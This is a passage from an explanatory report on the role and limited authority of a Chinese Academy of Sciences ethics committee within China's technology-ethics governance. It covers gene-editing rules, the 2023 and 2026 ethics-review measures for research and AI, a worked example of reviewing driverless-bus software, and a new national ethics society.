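| A national ethics body under the State Council (Lin's team, 2017), or one spanning government departments (Xu, 2019) | The leadership adopted a plan for a national technology ethics committee in July 2019 |
| Clear penalties (Xu, 2019) | The Criminal Law amendment of December 2020 |
| Guiding principles for medical research with gene editing (Wang Huiyuan and colleagues, 2021) | The ethics guidelines of July 2024 |
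| Clear lines of supervision (Lin's team, 2017) | Zou and colleagues still found overlapping agencies and no lead agency in 2025 |
| Public participation (Xu and others, 2019) | Zou and colleagues still found limited public involvement in lawmaking in 2025 |

There is no direct evidence that the committee caused any of these changes, although the timing fits in several cases. The 2019 symposium took place at about the same time as the decision on a national committee, too late to have prompted the plan. The symposium also demanded penalties, but delegates to China's annual political meetings had already called for tougher punishment that spring, according to Wang Huiyuan and colleagues. Lei and Zhai had also published proposals for reform in *Nature* in May. Zou and colleagues attribute the faster legislation to the He Jiankui case itself, and China Daily quotes a similar view.

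Lin's study is more likely to have had influence, because it proposed a national body two years before the leadership agreed to one. The resulting committee has a broader scope than the study proposed, covering artificial intelligence as well as the life sciences and medicine. According to Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, the committee lost its administrative function in 2023 and became an academic expert committee, which is further from what Lin and Xu wanted.

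The July 2024 guidelines, *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* (2024), came less than three years after Wang Huiyuan's team asked for guiding principles. They begin with human well-being, respect for people and caution, whereas Wang's team had put more emphasis on laboratory standards. By Zhang's count, they are at least the fourth recent national version of the ban on reproductive editing.

The guidelines call any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted", in the translation quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (2024). They may allow it once scientists have solved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. The 2015 summit had set similar conditions, and Bai Chunli, then president of CAS, had also argued for a ban until the technology matured and society had dealt with the ethical questions.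 Scientists can test whether editing has become safer, but it is much harder to tell when a society broadly agrees, especially if the public has little part in the discussion.

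## What authority does it have in China's system of technology ethics?

The committee has formal power only over CAS members and can otherwise only advise. It has no say in whether a research project goes ahead. Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies decide that through their own ethics review committees. Ministries and provincial governments supervise them, and the Ministry of Science and Technology guides the whole system.

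### The national committee and the science ministry

On 24 July 2019, a central Party commission on reform approved the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (国家科技伦理委员会). At the time, China lacked a rigorous way to supervise research ethics, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019), and the committee's job was to make regulation more detailed and better coordinated.

The 2022 *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* assigned the national committee to guide and coordinate the construction of the ethics system, with the science ministry running its secretariat, according to a 2025 English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other ministries and local governments had to report to the committee regularly. In February 2023 the committee passed the rules on ethics review of medical and life-science research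 involving people, which the National Health Commission and three other departments then issued with the State Council's agreement.

A month later the leadership reorganised the Party and the government. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* changed the national committee from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council to an expert committee under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a new Party body. The science ministry does the commission's executive work. When general rules on ethics review followed in September, the ministry's notice recorded the commission's approval and did not mention the national committee. The ministry also took charge of publishing the list of high-risk research, which the national committee was to draw up under the 2022 Opinions.

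The national committee is therefore now an advisory body too. But the September rules require the ministry to listen to its advice on important matters of ethics supervision, and the ministry has no such obligation to the Academic Divisions' committee.

### What the national rules require

The 2022 Opinions make organisations that do research responsible for managing its ethical risks. Those that work on sensitive subjects in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences must set up an ethics review committee. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose funding or awards, and the authorities can temporarily bar them from state-funded projects. The document also encourages institutions, think tanks, societies and scientists to study ethical problems before they arise. Much of what the Academic Divisions' committee does fits this description, but the Opinions don't mention CAS or assign the committee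 any task.

The trial review measures of September 2023 turned these principles into a procedure. CAS issued them jointly with the science ministry and eight other bodies, and they took effect that December. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an institution's ethics committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the institution. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. They include growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

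CAS's signature on the measures gives the committee no role in carrying them out. The measures apply to CAS as an organisation responsible for research, and they assign nothing to its elected members.

The trial measures on AI ethics review and services, dated 20 March 2026, apply the same system to AI. CAS was again one of ten issuers, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), and the recipients of the notice included CAS institutes. The CAS Institute of Physics reprinted the full text that spring in a bulletin on clean conduct.

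An institution's AI ethics committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Institutions that can't review a project themselves may hire a service centre, which local governments or ministries can set up. The industry ministry leads this work, while the science ministry remains responsible for technology ethics overall. In May the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The AI measures encourage research institutions and scientific societies to help write standards, so the committee could contribute, but the measures don't assign it a task either.

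### Three committees within CAS

In October 2022 the CAS Party group issued opinions on carrying out the national policy. They name the Academic Divisions' committee and distinguish its work from that of two other CAS bodies with similar names, but don't specify who sits on any of the three.

| Body | Position and membership | Remit | Powers in ethics cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee (学部科学道德建设委员会) | Part of the Academic Divisions; Hu Haiyan, a CAS member, as director | Conduct of CAS members, and research on technology ethics | Receives complaints about members, asks other bodies to investigate, and deals with confirmed violations |
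| CAS Science and Technology Ethics Committee (院科技伦理委员会) | Works under the CAS Party group | Ethics governance across CAS institutes, universities and companies | Registers their ethics committees, has experts re-check high-risk reviews, hears appeals and orders corrections |
| CAS Research Integrity Committee (院科研道德委员会) | A CAS body with its own office | Research integrity among staff and students | Its office investigates institutions and their heads |

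The CAS Science and Technology Ethics Committee has the most control over research. An institute must register an ethics review committee with it before taking on projects in sensitive fields. Registration lasts three years, and each institute must report on its ethics work every January.

The CAS Research Integrity Committee deals with ethics as well as honesty. In April 2019, five months after He Jiankui's announcement, it published a reminder on biomedical ethics. It told institutes to protect the independence of their ethics committees and barred anyone from signing a review document on a committee's behalf without the committee's collective approval.

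The overlap exists partly because the Party group decided to treat ethics violations as a form of research misconduct. Chang Zengyi had warned the committee's 2019 symposium against confusing the two subjects. The decision probably does little harm, because the violations on the Party group's list are fairly clear-cut. They include forging an approval, starting sensitive work without one, and changing the research plan without a new review.

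If someone accuses a CAS member of such a violation, the committee receives the complaint but does not investigate it alone. It asks the department or institution that employs the member to establish the facts. This is practical because the employer has access to the laboratory and its files. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a university gains prestige from having CAS members on its staff and may not want to find one guilty.

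The Party group's opinions also call for an annual technology ethics symposium, where CAS members, technical experts and ethicists can develop policy advice, and for the scientific community to speak up promptly about major ethical incidents. The Bureau of Academic Divisions, which does the committee's office work, is one of the departments responsible. This passage is the closest thing to an official assignment for the committee's work on technology ethics, although it does not name the committee.

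### An AI project at a CAS institute

Suppose a CAS institute wants to develop software for driverless buses. The project leader first applies to the institute's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, data sources, tests and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. CAS institutions already have their own rules for this. For example, the Suzhou Institute for Advanced Research, part of the CAS-run University of Science and Technology of China, issued a charter in April 2026 that requires applications for advance review of AI projects.

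At least five members of the ethics committee then meet. Under the AI measures, they consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. For the bus, they might ask whether the software can handle extreme weather, whether a person can take over, and whether its logs would be enough to determine the cause of a crash. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. The leader can appeal the decision, first to the institute's committee and then to the CAS Science and Technology Ethics Committee.

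The bus also needs an outside review. 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) lists three kinds of AI work that require one: highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people's safety or health; systems that combine people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; and algorithms that can mobilise or guide public opinion. A generative AI service might not need this review if the state already checks its ethics when registering or licensing it.

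Research institutions directly under central state bodies apply to the relevant national department, and a CAS institute probably belongs in this group. The department appoints at least five specialists in the field, along with experts in ethics and law, and replies within 30 days. The institute's committee makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. It must then check the project at least every six months and can stop it if the risks change.

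CAS's own rules also require its Science and Technology Ethics Committee to organise a re-check of high-risk reviews. These rules are older than both sets of national measures, so it is unclear whether the bus would go through two outside reviews or whether CAS would count one review for both purposes.

The Academic Divisions' committee has no role in this process. It would become involved only if the project leader were a CAS member and someone complained that the leader had, for example, faked the approval. An individual CAS member might serve on the outside panel, but as an expert in the field, not on the committee's behalf.

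There are good reasons to keep the committee out of project review. A committee that holds one symposium a year could hardly follow projects at every institute, and its members can't be experts in everything. The weakness of the system is that institutes review their own projects, even though they may gain money and recognition from them. Outside experts correct for this only in the listed fields.

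### Possible channels of influence

The committee's advice can reach the government in several ways, including through consultation reports written by CAS members. Lin Qishui's team used one to propose a national bioethics commission. These reports can go into detail and reach officials directly, but no national ethics rule requires a ministry to answer them, and outsiders can't trace the effect of unpublished ones.

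Members can also bring ideas to other organisations. Mei Hong spoke at the committee's symposium in 2025 and became president of a national ethics society the following year. A seat on the national committee would be more useful, since the science ministry is supposed to consult it. Gao Wen has a role there but does not represent the CAS committee, because Gao belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

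The committee could also have influenced the measures of 2023 and 2026 through CAS, which helped to issue them and has the same head as the Academic Divisions. CAS could easily have asked the committee for comments on the drafts, though neither set of measures mentions any.

Public meetings are the committee's most visible channel of influence. According to CASAD, the 2025 symposium aimed to build consensus and offer suggestions. Officials are free to ignore the suggestions, but such a meeting can influence how scientists think about a problem before the state regulates it, and journalists can report what the speakers said.

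### The China Society for Ethics of Science and Technology

The committee gained a potential rival on 27 November 2026, when the China Society for Ethics of Science and Technology (中国科技伦理学会) opened at Fudan University in Shanghai, where its secretariat is based. The 2022 Opinions had called for a society of that name. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, supervises the new society and announced that it and the Ministry of Civil Affairs had approved the registration.

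Mei described the society as a bridge between the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The society will work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice, train people and cooperate with foreign scholars. Gao Yali reported in *China Science Daily* that it also plans to promote 科学道德和学风建设, or "scientific morality and academic culture". The committee's Chinese name also includes 科学道德 ("scientific morality").

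The society's functions therefore now include nearly everything the committee does apart from disciplining CAS members. The society may also be better placed to write practical rules. Researchers and institutions join it voluntarily, so it can include the philosophers and lawyers whom the committee has to invite. Both sets of trial measures also allow scientific societies to write detailed norms for ethics review in their fields, but the committee is part of a state academy and is not such a society.

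The committee still has the prestige of the CAS title and the Academic Divisions' established role as advisers to the state. The two bodies could divide the work sensibly, with the society drafting standards and the committee bringing in senior scientists to test them. Mei knows both bodies, which should help them do this.

### Jiang Xiaojuan's criticism

Jiang Xiaojuan, a specialist in social governance at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, helped unveil the society's plaque and called its founding an important step. At its first annual conference, held alongside the launch, she said that technology ethics had enough consensus but too little action, Liu Yin reported in *Science and Technology Daily*. She argued that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete standards of measurement. She wanted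 markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government keeps control of the most important prohibitions.

Her criticism fits the committee's symposia well. Another meeting to build consensus adds little if scientists already agree that they should use AI honestly and keep it under control. The criticism is less fair to the trial measures, which set deadlines, voting rules and penalties, though they also lack standards of measurement. Under the AI measures, reviewers consider whether users can intervene in a system's basic operation, but the measures don't specify how quickly or reliably an intervention has to work. Two institutes could therefore judge the same driverless bus differently and both claim to have followed the rules.

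Advisory work could help here without any enforcement power. The committee could commission engineers and ethicists to design a test for human control, try it on several systems and offer the results to the ministries. An institute's ethics committee has little time to do this during a 30-day review. The work would have to be quick, however. Xu Zhihong's gene-editing study for the Academic Divisions seems to have taken about four years, and an AI test that took as long would probably be out of date before anyone used it.
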